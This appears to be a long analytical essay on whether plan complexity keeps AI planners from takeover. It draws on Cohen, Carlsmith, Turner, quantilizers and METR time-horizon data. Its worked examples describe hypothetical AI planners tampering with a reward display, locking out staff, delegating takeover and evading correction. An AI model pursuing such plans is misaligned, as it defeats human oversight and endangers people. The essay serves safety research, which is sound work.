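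6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one at a game that it is possible to win. Cohen treats this as little more than a definition of dangerously advanced AI, and he makes no claim about "merely Einstein-level agents".

The complexity objection applies mainly to the last two. A winning plan may exist that the agent can't find, but Cohen rules this out by considering only agents good enough to find it. The objection therefore remains open for weaker agents, for which it was already most plausible.

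One proposed remedy is to have the agent judge future plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by rewriting that function. Cohen answers that the agent would still tamper with the function's inputs. In the shop, a planner with the fixed rule "count the number on the screen" would leave the rule alone and change the screen. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* treats input tampering as a separate problem. Cohen thinks the paper's solution to it requires designers to give the agent a perfect model of the world, which nobody knows how to write.

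The catastrophe comes from what the agent does to protect the number after changing it. In Cohen and colleagues' summary of the 2022 argument, any behaviour that makes nearly maximal long-term reward almost certain must include extensive control over threats to the agent, including people. Switching the agent off may come too late, because it could already have started a helper whose only task is to protect the reward. Cohen argues that a plan that failed without the original agent would have "an unnecessary weakness". Such a plan combines a cheat with delegation, and both are short. Delegation makes the reward more secure, so the plan's appeal over the cheat alone depends on how much the extra security is worth to the planner.

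### When a cheap cheat is enough

This can be worked out for the furniture shop, with invented numbers. Sales are normally $1 million a day, and the screen can show at most $999,999,999, or roughly $1,000 million. The planner's objective score is the expected average of the displayed figure over its planning period, in millions of dollars. It considers four plans:

- Sell more furniture, which raises sales by 20 percent from the first day.
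- Overwrite the figure with the maximum. At the end of each day there is a 10 percent chance that the staff notice and restore the true figure for good.
- Overwrite the figure and lock the staff out of the database, which cuts that chance to 0.1 percent a day.
- Tell a more capable system to keep the figure at its maximum. This system attempts a takeover that lasts a year, and it has a 5 percent chance of success. If it succeeds, the figure stays at the maximum from then on. If it fails, the figure never changes.

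If q is the daily chance of correction, the expected number of days with a false figure over T days is (1 − (1 − q)^T)/q. Over 1,000 days, this gives 10 days for the simple cheat and about 632 for the protected one.

| Plan | Length | Score over 1 day | Score over 1,000 days | Score over 100,000 days | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell more furniture | Thousands of actions | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
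| Overwrite the figure | One command | 1,000 | 11 | 1.1 | Bad decisions at one shop |
| Overwrite it and lock out the staff | Perhaps a few dozen commands | 1,000 | 633 | 11 | Serious for the shop |
| Instruct a more capable system | One instruction, plus the delegate's own long and unknown plan | 1 | 33 | 51 | Catastrophic if it succeeds |

Over one day, the simple cheat earns the maximum and a takeover would only waste time. This case best supports the idea that harmless cheats displace dangerous plans. Over 1,000 days, the planner has a reason to lock out the staff but still none to take over the world, because a takeover would need more than a 99 percent chance of success to score higher than the lockout. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, the simple cheat scores less than honest selling. Takeover scores highest, and would with any chance of success above about 1 percent.

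The length of the planning period matters because people may correct a cheat before the period ends. If nobody will undo the cheat, the plan can stay short. A planner that expects correction has to add steps to prevent it, such as locking out the staff, misleading the police and protecting the power supply, and a plan with enough of these steps is a takeover. Each step makes the plan longer and adds a way for it to fail. Requiring a person to approve every action also complicates the plan, because every step must then look innocent, and each added condition strengthens the complexity objection somewhat. Cohen's essay gives approval little value as a safeguard, on the grounds that any plan for gaining power already has to look innocent, but having to look innocent at every step is a stricter requirement.

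Displacement also requires the score to depend on the measurement. If W predicts the amount of furniture sold and the planner scores plans by that amount, overwriting the screen doesn't raise the score. Shah's paperclip planner likewise counts the paperclips it predicts will exist, so it has no display to tamper with. Even when the score does depend on the display, displacement depends on the display having a maximum figure. If the screen could show a number of any length, more storage would allow a longer number, so gathering resources would keep raising the score after the planner had full control of the database.

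Harmless cheats may also become rarer as people find them. A shop that discovers a false figure will correct it and then probably block the planner's access to the database or retrain the planner. Developers already respond this way when AI systems exploit flaws in their tests. These fixes remove the easily noticed cheats, which tend to be short and clumsy, and leave those that involve hiding or resisting correction. If the developers also make the score harder to fake, honest selling may become the best remaining plan. Otherwise, the planner has a stronger reason to look for a more elaborate cheat than it had at the start.

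The plan with the highest score over a 100,000-day horizon is a single instruction, which a generator could easily propose. Its score of 51 comes almost entirely from W's prediction that the delegate has a 5 percent chance of taking control. W could not have learned that figure from earlier attempts, because there were none. If W predicted 0.5 percent, the instruction would score about 6 and the planner would lock out the staff instead.

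## When a harmless plan is good enough

In the furniture example, the planner avoided a takeover whenever another plan scored higher. Whether a simpler, harmless plan is good enough depends partly on the plans' scores and partly on how the planner uses them, because two planners can agree on every plan's score and still choose different plans.

### Satisficing and maximizing

A satisficing planner stops at the first plan whose score passes a set threshold. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* takes the idea from a 1955 paper by the economist Herbert Simon. A best-of-n planner draws n plans from its generator and carries out the one with the highest objective score. A full maximizer compares every possible plan. No real planner can do this for a large task, but best-of-n comes closer as n grows.

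In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith cites Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can check and recheck that the paperclip exists, and make some spares. Suppose the AI's score is the probability that it ends up with a paperclip. Making one and putting it in a drawer scores 0.9999, and a successful takeover scores 1. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.99 makes the paperclip and stops. A maximizer that is sure a takeover would succeed chooses the takeover, even though it raises the score by only 0.0001.

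The answer changes if the takeover can fail. Let s be the chance that it succeeds, h the score of the harmless plan, and b the chance that the paperclip survives a failed attempt. The takeover scores s + (1 − s)b, which is higher than h only if

s > (h − b)/(1 − b).

If the AI always loses its paperclip when a takeover fails, b is 0 and the takeover has to succeed more than 99.99 percent of the time. If the paperclip survives 99 percent of failures, the takeover still has to succeed more than 99 percent of the time. But if failure leaves the paperclip as safe as before, b equals h and any chance of success is enough. So the AI pursues the tiny gain only if the risk is almost zero. Carlsmith thinks the silliness of the example shows how easy Bostrom imagines takeover to be.

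A planner with several aims has more reason to avoid a dangerous plan, because the plan may interfere with some of them. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make one paperclip and also to spend the coming week with their family. Taking over the world would make the paperclip slightly more certain but would mean a month away from home, so this person would much rather stay with their family.

A good enough harmless plan is harder to find when the goal has no limit, such as making as many paperclips as possible. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that an AI with such a goal could still do well by selling its labour and buying paperclips lawfully. A violent takeover would be risky and take a lot of resources, because people and other AIs would fight back. The commenter adds that as takeover gets easier, its advantage over compromise may also shrink. Another commenter expects such AIs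 to share almost none of our values and to place close to zero value on the best harmless option.

In the earlier example, a takeover yielded 10³⁰ paperclips. If the AI simply counts paperclips, lawful trade would have to yield 10²⁴ to match even a one in a million chance of that takeover succeeding. At a gram each, that many paperclips would weigh about as much as the Earth's oceans. The commenter's argument is more convincing for an AI that dislikes risk or gets less from each additional paperclip.

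### How many plans the planner draws

If the generator proposes dangerous plans with probability p per try, and the tries are independent, a best-of-n planner draws at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at one in a million, this is about 0.1 percent for 1,000 draws and 63 percent for a million.

The planner chooses a dangerous plan only if that plan has the highest score in the batch. Suppose one draw in 10,000 is a harmless plan that scores higher than the dangerous one. Drawing more plans makes a dangerous plan more likely to turn up, but it also makes it more likely that one of these harmless plans turns up and outscores it.

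| Draws | Chance that the batch contains a dangerous plan | Chance that the planner chooses it, if dangerous plans always score highest | Chance that the planner chooses it, if one draw in 10,000 is harmless and scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 0.0004% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 63% | Practically zero |

For a best-of-n planner to be safe, some harmless plans must score higher than the dangerous ones and be common enough to turn up in n draws. It isn't enough for harmless plans in general to be simple and common. More search can therefore make the planner safer, but only if the highest-scoring plans are harmless.

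A satisficer doesn't need the best plans to be harmless. Suppose each try yields a harmless plan that passes the threshold with probability g, and a dangerous one that passes with probability d. The chance that the first plan to pass is dangerous is

d/(g + d).

If g is 1 percent and d is one in a million, the chance that the first plan to pass is dangerous is about one in 10,000, however long the satisficer is allowed to search. If the task is so hard, or the threshold so high, that g falls to one in 100 million while d stays the same, that chance rises to 99 percent. Satisficing is therefore a good safeguard for an easy task like ordering paperclips, but it may be a very poor one for a task as hard as whole-brain emulation.

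### Quantilizers

A satisficer might also build a maximizer, since maximizing is a very effective way to pass a threshold. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) raises this problem and introduces the quantilizer, a design by then-MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor that might avoid it. A quantilizer chooses at random among the best plans in a base distribution, which might, for example, weight each plan by how likely a person would be to carry it out.

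The quantilizer ranks the plans by score and keeps the best ones until their probabilities under D add up to a chosen fraction, q. It then samples from the plans it has kept. To make their probabilities add up to 1, it divides each of them by q. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks plan a, then

- Q(a) = D(a)/q for a plan above the cut-off, and
- Q(a) = 0 for a plan below it.

A plan exactly at the cut-off gets whatever probability remains. This can't be more than D(a)/q, because the plans above the cut-off and this plan together have a probability of at least q under D. Therefore Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every plan, as Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, also proves. Adding up all the dangerous plans gives

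Q(dangerous) ≤ D(dangerous)/q.

The expected harm from using a quantilizer follows the same pattern. With q = 0.1, it is at most ten times the expected harm from sampling from D itself, and with q = 0.01, at most a hundred times. *Embedded Agency* compares the design to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. If the heap has a thousand apples and we pick at random from the hundred that look best, the chance of getting the rotten one is at most 1 percent, even if it looks better than all the others.

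Best-of-n has a similar bound, because n draws contain a dangerous plan with probability at most np. If each draw has a one in a million chance of being dangerous, a best-of-1,000 planner and a quantilizer with q = 0.001 both limit the risk of carrying out a dangerous plan to about 0.1 percent. They differ when the planner draws more plans. Suppose it draws a million, and dangerous plans score higher than harmless ones. If it carries out the best plan, the risk is 63 percent. If it picks at random from the best 1,000, roughly as a quantilizer would, the risk stays at about 0.1 percent.

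Taylor gives another reason for choosing this way in *Another view of quantilizers*. Suppose the objective score overrates plans drawn from D by at most one point on average. It could overrate a one in a million plan by a million points, because that would add only one point to the average. A maximizer would choose such a plan, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose plans that the score overrates by at most 100 points on average. Taylor proves that a quantilizer is the best choice if we assume the worst about where the errors are.

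Carey shows that this guarantee holds only if there is a limit to how much the score can underrate a plan. Suppose people's plans include valuable things that the score doesn't count, and these make up for a few disasters that it also doesn't count. The score then looks accurate on average, but the top-scoring plans might include the disasters without the valuable things. In this case, only pure imitation of people has a guarantee.

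He also tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, each with a score that an agent could exploit. In pinball, for instance, the agent could keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, an agent trained to maximize the score exploited it and did badly by the true measure, and the quantilizers did better. But the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two tasks and clearly better only in one, with q = 0.01. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, where imitation did better. The experiments were also small, and they tested simple tricks for raising a score rather than dangerous plans.

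### When the bound is no comfort

The bound is useful only if dangerous plans are rare enough under the base distribution, D. If one plan in a hundred under D is dangerous and these plans score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will always pick one. *Embedded Agency* asks where we would get a trustworthy distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling from a generative model, such as a language model, under suitable conditions. But a model that imitates people may overestimate how often they do strange things, as Mixtral apparently did with silence, and dividing by q magnifies the error. According to MIRI, a quantilizer won't delegate to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under D. That protection has probably weakened, because people now routinely hand work to capable AI systems.

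The bound also weakens with repeated use. If each use carries a 0.1 percent risk, a thousand independent uses carry a 63 percent risk. Quantilizing each step of a plan separately is much worse. Suppose a takeover takes ten steps, and D gives the action it needs at each step a probability of 0.1. The whole plan then has a probability of one in ten billion under D. Quantilizing once over whole plans with q = 0.1 raises this to at most one in a billion, but quantilizing at every step with the same q could raise each step's probability to 1, making the takeover certain. MIRI noted in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

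Finally, a quantilizer may need a very small q to be useful. Suppose people use a joystick to make a robot fetch coffee, and they succeed half the time. A quantilizer based on their actions with q = 0.25 would nearly always succeed, and no sequence of movements would be more than four times as likely as when a person held the joystick. Now suppose that only one in a billion of the plans people would propose for a task succeeds. To succeed reliably, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion, and under that bound a dangerous plan that is just as rare could become certain. If the cut-off admits exactly the plans that work, the chance of a dangerous one is again d/(g + d), as it was for the satisficer.

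Designers can even build the complexity objection into a planner by making it a quantilizer. Suppose D gives a plan of n bits a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. In the toy count, the harmless plan took 30 bits and the takeover plan 50. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻³⁰ could reach the harmless plan, but it would choose that takeover plan with a probability of at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The bound would not protect against a takeover plan of 30 bits or fewer, so the short-plan reply applies here too.

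No one seems to be close to using quantilizers in practice. The reference page *Quantilization* describes them as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) bases this family of methods on the intuition that finding a way to cheat takes more optimization than finding the intended behaviour. That would not hold for a cheat as simple as overwriting a number in a database. The paper also predicts that limiting how hard a system optimizes would reduce its performance across the board, and so questions whether doing this is worthwhile. It describes limiting how far ahead training rewards a system for planning as more promising, and cites a test in which this prevented multi-step cheating on programming tasks. In the furniture example too, takeover scored highest only over the longest period.

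### Refusing a plan that would work

All the rules so far compare plans only by their objective score. A system could also reject a plan because it is dangerous, even if it has the best chance of success, and look for another. Alexander Turner, whose theorems on power-seeking Thorstad criticizes, argues that this possibility undermines the claim that danger lies in the space of plans itself. The plans a system produces depend partly on facts about the world (which plans exist and how well they would work) and partly on what he calls the system's psychology, meaning anything that affects how it works out its next action.

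Turner distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. Instrumental convergence is about most goals, whereas Bensinger's random-plan claim, which Turner calls success-conditioned convergence, is about most plans that achieve some very hard goal. He thinks both claims depend on assumptions about how a system chooses. Weighting plans by length, for example, is an assumption about which plans a system would come up with.

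The facts about a task determine how much choosing a safe plan lowers the chance of success. If the most reliable plan succeeds 95 percent of the time and the most reliable safe plan 80 percent of the time, the loss is 15 percentage points. Turner calls this loss the alignment tax. Some tasks have no safe plan, and for those the danger lies in attempting the task. When there is a safe plan, whether the system chooses it despite the lower chance of success depends on its psychology.

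This seems right as a point of logic, and it applies to the complexity objection too, because a planner might avoid takeover plans that are easy to find. But refusing dangerous plans requires recognising them. Suppose 1 percent of the working plans a system finds are harmless, and its check wrongly accepts one dangerous plan in a thousand. If the system checks working plans until one passes, it will check about 91 on average, and the plan it accepts will be dangerous 9 percent of the time. If only one working plan in a million is harmless, 99.9 percent of the plans it accepts will be dangerous. Refusal makes the system safe only if the check's error rate is much lower than the share of working plans that are harmless.

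Mistakes may also be more common among the plans that a system rates highest. Carlsmith describes the worry that an AI with a strict rule against lying or killing will find a plan that does much the same thing without meeting the AI's definition of "lying" or "killing". He thinks this is most likely if the AI has a very wide range of easy routes to takeover. If it has only a few, such as hacking data centres and deceiving people, developers may be able to rule them out even with fairly imprecise training.

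One reply to Turner compares plans to arrangements of gas molecules. Two equal containers are connected by a sliding door, and someone wants to close it with more than 55 percent of the molecules on the left. A device could in principle track the molecules and open and close the door at the right moments. In practice nobody will manage it, and the best simple explanation is that very few arrangements of the gas have that many molecules on the left. With only 10,000 molecules, the chance of such an arrangement is about one in 10²³. Similarly, "most plans that work are lethal" might be a good first explanation of why an actual AI's plan would be lethal, even though a different AI could have chosen another plan. The person who makes this comparison doesn't claim to know whether it holds.

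The analogy works only if the selection of plans depends little on whether they are safe. Developers train systems partly on people's judgements of what the systems do, so there is some selection for safety, though it may not work well on tasks far beyond those used in training.

Another reply is that training for hard tasks rewards success, so if most of the plans that succeed are dangerous, training should produce systems that tend to propose dangerous plans. A crude model shows how fast this could happen. Suppose a generator proposes harmless plans 90 percent of the time and dangerous ones 0.1 percent of the time, and the rest of its output is useless. The harmless plans work 1 percent of the time and the dangerous ones 90 percent of the time. If each round of training multiplies a plan's probability by its success rate and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, dangerous plans make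 up 9 percent of the output after one round and 90 percent after two.

Turner accepts a version of this reply as a reasonable conjecture. Optimizing hard for success might by default lead to a psychology that selects dangerous plans, largely because so many successful plans are unsafe. But the crude model assumes that dangerous plans succeed during training, whereas developers mostly use tasks with ordinary solutions and settings where takeover is impossible. Training is more likely to reinforce general habits, such as persisting, getting around obstacles and acquiring whatever access a task needs. These habits are harmless in most plans, but they could make several steps of a takeover more likely.

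A third reply is that a careful system is possible, but if refusing dangerous plans makes it less capable, a competitor may build one that doesn't refuse. Turner answers that this is an argument about economics, which is true but doesn't make it less worrying.

A milder selection rule wouldn't necessarily help either. Turner's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives conditions on how a system turns goals into choices. Systems that meet these conditions seek power under most goals. Some satisficers can meet them, as can perfect optimizers.

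*Two Tales of AI Takeover* discusses whether capable systems need a lasting goal at all. A useful assistant has to pursue ends and overcome obstacles, but the ends can come from each request. When a user asks it to make sure they get to a meeting next Thursday, it may set reminders and plan several days ahead. When the next user asks a scientific question, it works on that instead, and it doesn't need a goal that spans both tasks. Such a system has little reason to prefer a takeover that serves a permanent aim. But a single request could still favour a dangerous plan if the task is large and long enough, as in the example of keeping the shop's sales figure high for 274 years.

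### Plans that the search leaves out

A planner has to consider a plan before refusing it. One of Carlsmith's conditions for an AI to rationally seek to take over is "takeover-inclusive search", which means that the AI's search includes at least one plan for taking over. The AI must therefore know enough about the world to see how takeover could be possible and what it would gain.

Carlsmith describes two ways a search can leave out dangerous plans. In the first, the planner would reject the plan if it thought of it. Someone fetching you a coffee probably won't consider taking over the world to make sure you get it, but if they did, they would immediately reject the idea. In the second, the planner would choose the plan if it thought of it, so leaving it out is a mistake from the planner's own point of view. Carlsmith compares this to a sociopath who feels no guilt and would happily rob an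 elderly neighbour, but hasn't thought of it.

Carlsmith expects takeover-inclusive search by default in AI systems that are smarter than people and search widely enough. He also suggests that developers might remove takeover plans if they learn to edit or filter which plans a system considers. This could work well for the coffee case, but for the sociopath it would have to work every time, because a single lapse would be enough.

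Suppose a company asks a very capable programming agent to write some software. The agent may understand that controlling the world would slightly raise its chance of finishing the job, but still start thinking about data structures and never consider takeover, because training has shaped it to do what leads to good code. It doesn't search all possible actions for the one most likely to produce the software. If someone presented it with the argument for takeover, it might agree with the logic and keep coding. Human experts often work this way. A chess master, for example, may see a good move at once without comparing all the legal ones.

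Critics of this example think it relies too much on the limits of present systems. People got to the Moon by reasoning backwards from the result they wanted, and such reasoning tends to win wherever competition is fierce. A system that works only by trained habit may lose to one that looks for whatever works. Both sides can be right about different tasks. Habit is enough to write ordinary software, but an agent has to look for new options if it lacks access to a server it needs or if the task is unlike anything in its training. It is then most likely to consider plans that nobody trained it to consider, though it could still just ask for a password.

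### Three reasons why a dangerous plan is missing

Suppose a planner has completed thousands of tasks without producing a dangerous plan. Such plans may be too complex for it to find. Like the programming agent, it may be able to find them but not look for them. Or it may find them and reject them. All three explanations fit the planner's record, but they lead to different expectations about more capable systems.

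| Explanation | If someone supplied the plan | As capability grows |
|---|---|---|
| Too complex to find | The planner would carry it out if it scored highest | Dangerous plans become more likely with better generators, more draws and more delegation |
| Not looked for | The planner might reject it or adopt it | Dangerous plans stay rare on familiar tasks but could appear suddenly when a task forces a wider search |
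| Found and rejected | The planner would reject it again | Depends on why the planner rejects it |

The complexity objection relies only on the first of these explanations, so it gives the least reassurance about the future. If complexity is all that stops a planner, each improvement in search removes some of the protection. Developers could try to measure this in a closed test environment by giving the planner more attempts or supplying a step it couldn't find by itself. If the planner then finds dangerous plans and prefers them, complexity had been keeping it safe.

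If the planner hasn't searched for dangerous plans, more runs on familiar tasks may not reveal any, because it will repeat the same behavior. Blocking the usual route to its goal would be a better test.

A planner that finds and rejects dangerous plans may do so because they would harm people or because they would probably fail. Carlsmith includes both reasons among the factors an AI would weigh, along with how much it values the best harmless plan and how much it dislikes the prospect of failure. An objection to causing harm can persist however capable the planner becomes, provided that further training doesn't weaken it and the planner doesn't find a way around it. An objection based on the odds weakens as the odds improve, and for the furniture shop's planner, over the longest period, it disappears once the predicted chance of success passes about 1 percent.

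## Whether long plans work when carried out

Even if a planner's search finds a long takeover plan with little compute, the plan's steps still have to succeed in the world, and the planner weighs the odds that they will. The complexity objection's fourth premise is that complex plans score lower because they are likely to fail.

Suppose a plan has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p independently of the others, and the plan fails if any step fails. The plan then works with probability pⁿ. At 99 percent per step, a plan of 100 steps works 37 percent of the time, and a plan of 500 steps works less than 1 percent of the time. A takeover would surely need more than 500 steps, so by this calculation it would almost certainly fail.

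### Repairing mistakes

Few real plans collapse at the first mistake. A courier who drives to the wrong house can read the number on the door and go on to the right one. If one step in a hundred fails, and the planner notices and repairs nine in ten of those failures, only one step in a thousand ruins the plan, and a 100-step plan succeeds about 90 percent of the time.

| Steps, at 99% each | No repairs | Planner repairs 9 in 10 failures | Planner repairs 99 in 100 failures |
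|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
| 5,000 | Practically zero | 0.7% | 61% |

If a planner repairs nine in ten failures, its plan can be ten times as long at the same risk. A plan's length is therefore a poor guide to its chance of success unless we also know how often the planner catches its mistakes.

Some steps can't be retried if they fail. Suppose ten of the 100 steps are of this kind and each has a 90 percent chance of success, while the planner repairs failures in the other 90 as before. The plan then works about 32 percent of the time, and nearly all the risk of failure comes from those ten steps. A takeover probably includes several such steps, for example the first open move against people who could switch the system off.

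### Alternative routes and multiplied probabilities

The simple product also assumes that there is only one way to do each stage of the plan. A plan with five stages, each with a 50 percent chance of success, works about 3 percent of the time. If the planner has three independent ways to do each stage, each with the same 50 percent chance, and can try them in turn, each stage succeeds 87.5 percent of the time and the whole plan about 51 percent.

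But the routes may not be independent. If each failed attempt has an even chance of alerting people, and an alert ends the plan, the figure drops from 51 to 12 percent. That is still four times the estimate for a single route.

People disagree about how far to trust estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of each stage. Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities to estimate a roughly 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070. Yudkowsky calls the way such estimates can go wrong the "multiple-stage fallacy". In 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him roughly an even chance at each, and arrived at 2 percent, but Trump won the nomination. One mistake in such estimates is to judge each stage separately, even though getting through the early stages is evidence about the later ones.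 Suppose a plan has five stages, and the AI system carrying it out is equally likely to be strong, with a 90 percent chance at every stage, or weak, with a 10 percent chance. Its average chance at each stage is 50 percent, and multiplying those averages gives about 3 percent, but its actual chance of getting through all five is about 30 percent.

A story with many plausible details tends to seem more likely than it is, so it is risky not to multiply the probabilities of its steps. Multiplying is sound if each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded and the total includes other routes to the same outcome. Nobody has the data to estimate these probabilities for an AI takeover.

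### What failure does to the score

In the paperclip example, a takeover had to be likely enough to succeed before it outscored the harmless plan. The same condition can also cover what the planner dislikes about the steps along the way. Let s again be the predicted chance of success, N the score of the best harmless plan, F the score of a failed takeover, and A the score of a successful one after subtracting those dislikes. The takeover scores higher only if

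s > (N − F)/(A − F).

This assumes that failure is worse for the planner than its harmless plan, and that success is better.

In a later essay on power-seeking, Carlsmith illustrates these factors with an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has a 50 percent chance of getting away with it, and if she does, she will have to live abroad under another name. Suppose she scores her normal job at 100, a successful theft at 150 and getting caught at −300. The theft is better than keeping her job only if its chance of success is above 89 percent. At 50 percent, its expected score is −75, so she keeps her job.

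Now suppose the theft takes 100 steps. If she gets each one right 99 percent of the time, her chance of success is 37 percent, well short of what she needs. If she learns to repair nine in ten of her mistakes, her chance rises to 90 percent and the theft scores 107. She now steals, though her values have not changed. Likewise, if a planner stays honest only because it expects to fail, this protection weakens as the planner becomes more competent.

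In the extreme case, as in Bostrom's paperclip example, takeover is so easy for the system that even a tiny gain is reason enough to attempt it. Carlsmith thinks we should try to avoid this and may well be able to. For instance, people can lower s by improving security, or raise N by making honest work more attractive to the system. Societies prevent crime similarly, by making it hard and by teaching children that it is wrong.

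None of this deters a planner that overrates its own reliability, and even a failed takeover could kill a great many people.

### How long a task AI systems can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has measured how reliability falls as tasks get longer. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. A system's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. Early results fit the fourth premise well. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps.

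*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that study, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50 percent success but only 15 minutes at 80 percent. Anyone who needed more reliable work therefore had to give it much shorter tasks.

Horizons have grown very quickly since. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and updated its measurements again in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). Faisal (2026), citing a report by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The length is presumably measured at the usual 50 percent success rate.

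The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of that analysis.

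Equal multiples of the time a task takes humans may not require equal gains in AI ability, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

For takeover, the more important gap is at high reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR (2026) acknowledges that even the 80 percent figures are not fully independent measurements. The method fits a two-parameter curve to all the results, so a model that improves on tasks it rarely completes can end up with a lower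 80 percent horizon.

### Whether the failure rate changes along the way

What do these horizons imply for much longer plans? Ord's 2025 paper proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time that a task takes. It then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If h is its 50 percent horizon, it completes a task of length t with probability

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

If an agent's failure rate is constant, doubling the length of a task squares its chance of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of finishing two days' work. Its 80 percent horizon, the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time, should be about a third of its 50 percent horizon, and its 99 percent horizon about a seventieth. Ord takes this model's fit to the data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that all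 have to succeed, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better on long tasks. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and more than 20 percent of the time at 12 hours, where a constant failure rate implies about 6 percent.

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds one parameter, k:

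S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

With k = 1 the failure rate is constant, and with k below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The value of k makes a very large difference for long plans. For example, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours might attempt a task that would take a person 2,000 hours, about a working year.

| Failure rate | Chance of finishing the 2,000-hour task |
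|---|---|
| Constant (k = 1) | About one in a quadrillion |
| Falling as in the estimates for AI agents (k = 0.6) | 0.07% |
| Falling as in the estimates for people (k = 0.37) | 5% |

The evidence for a falling failure rate also has a statistical problem. Suppose an agent fails at a constant 50 percent per hour on half of all tasks and 5 percent per hour on the other half. It completes about 40 percent of five-hour tasks and 30 percent of ten-hour tasks. If all tasks shared one constant rate that gave 40 percent at five hours, it would complete only 16 percent of the ten-hour tasks. The agent's failure rate therefore seems to fall with task length, although it never changes within any task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves are also compatible with a failure rate that *rises* during a task, so measuring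 the same curves more precisely can't settle whether the rate falls within a task.

Zhao looks instead at repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, doing a one-hour task twice is as risky as doing a two-hour task once. If the agent succeeds in both one-hour runs more often than in a single two-hour run, the rate is probably rising. Zhao finds no evidence of a falling rate in METR's data. For the five most capable models in an older release, the results point to a rising one. In a newer release, the evidence for a rising rate depends on which tasks he includes, and it disappears if he uses only tasks that METR timed with real people. He also makes assumptions that he can't verify from the data, such as that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. Nobody yet knows which row of the table is closest to the truth, and a rising rate would be worse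 than any of them.

OpenAI's figures for its own research work show the same ambiguity. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the company's agents complete 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight, up from 23 and 13 percent in March. If doubling a task's length squared the chance of success, the current rate for the longer tasks would be about 21 percent, not 35. But the agents succeed at 79 percent of jobs that involve monitoring a training run and only 25 percent of those that involve writing code to serve models to users, so a mixture of easy and hard tasks could explain the difference.

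### Executing a plan that someone else supplies

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) lengthen a single task rather than mixing different ones. They give a model the plan and all the knowledge it needs, so it only has to execute simple steps such as adding numbers to a running total. If the model's accuracy per step is a constant p, it has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is about 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 percent, so a gain of less than one percentage point lets the model complete a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

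In the experiments, accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when the text contained their own earlier ones. A plan can therefore fail sooner than we would predict by multiplying together a fixed accuracy for each step. Making the models larger didn't stop earlier mistakes from leading to more, but letting them reason before each answer largely did.

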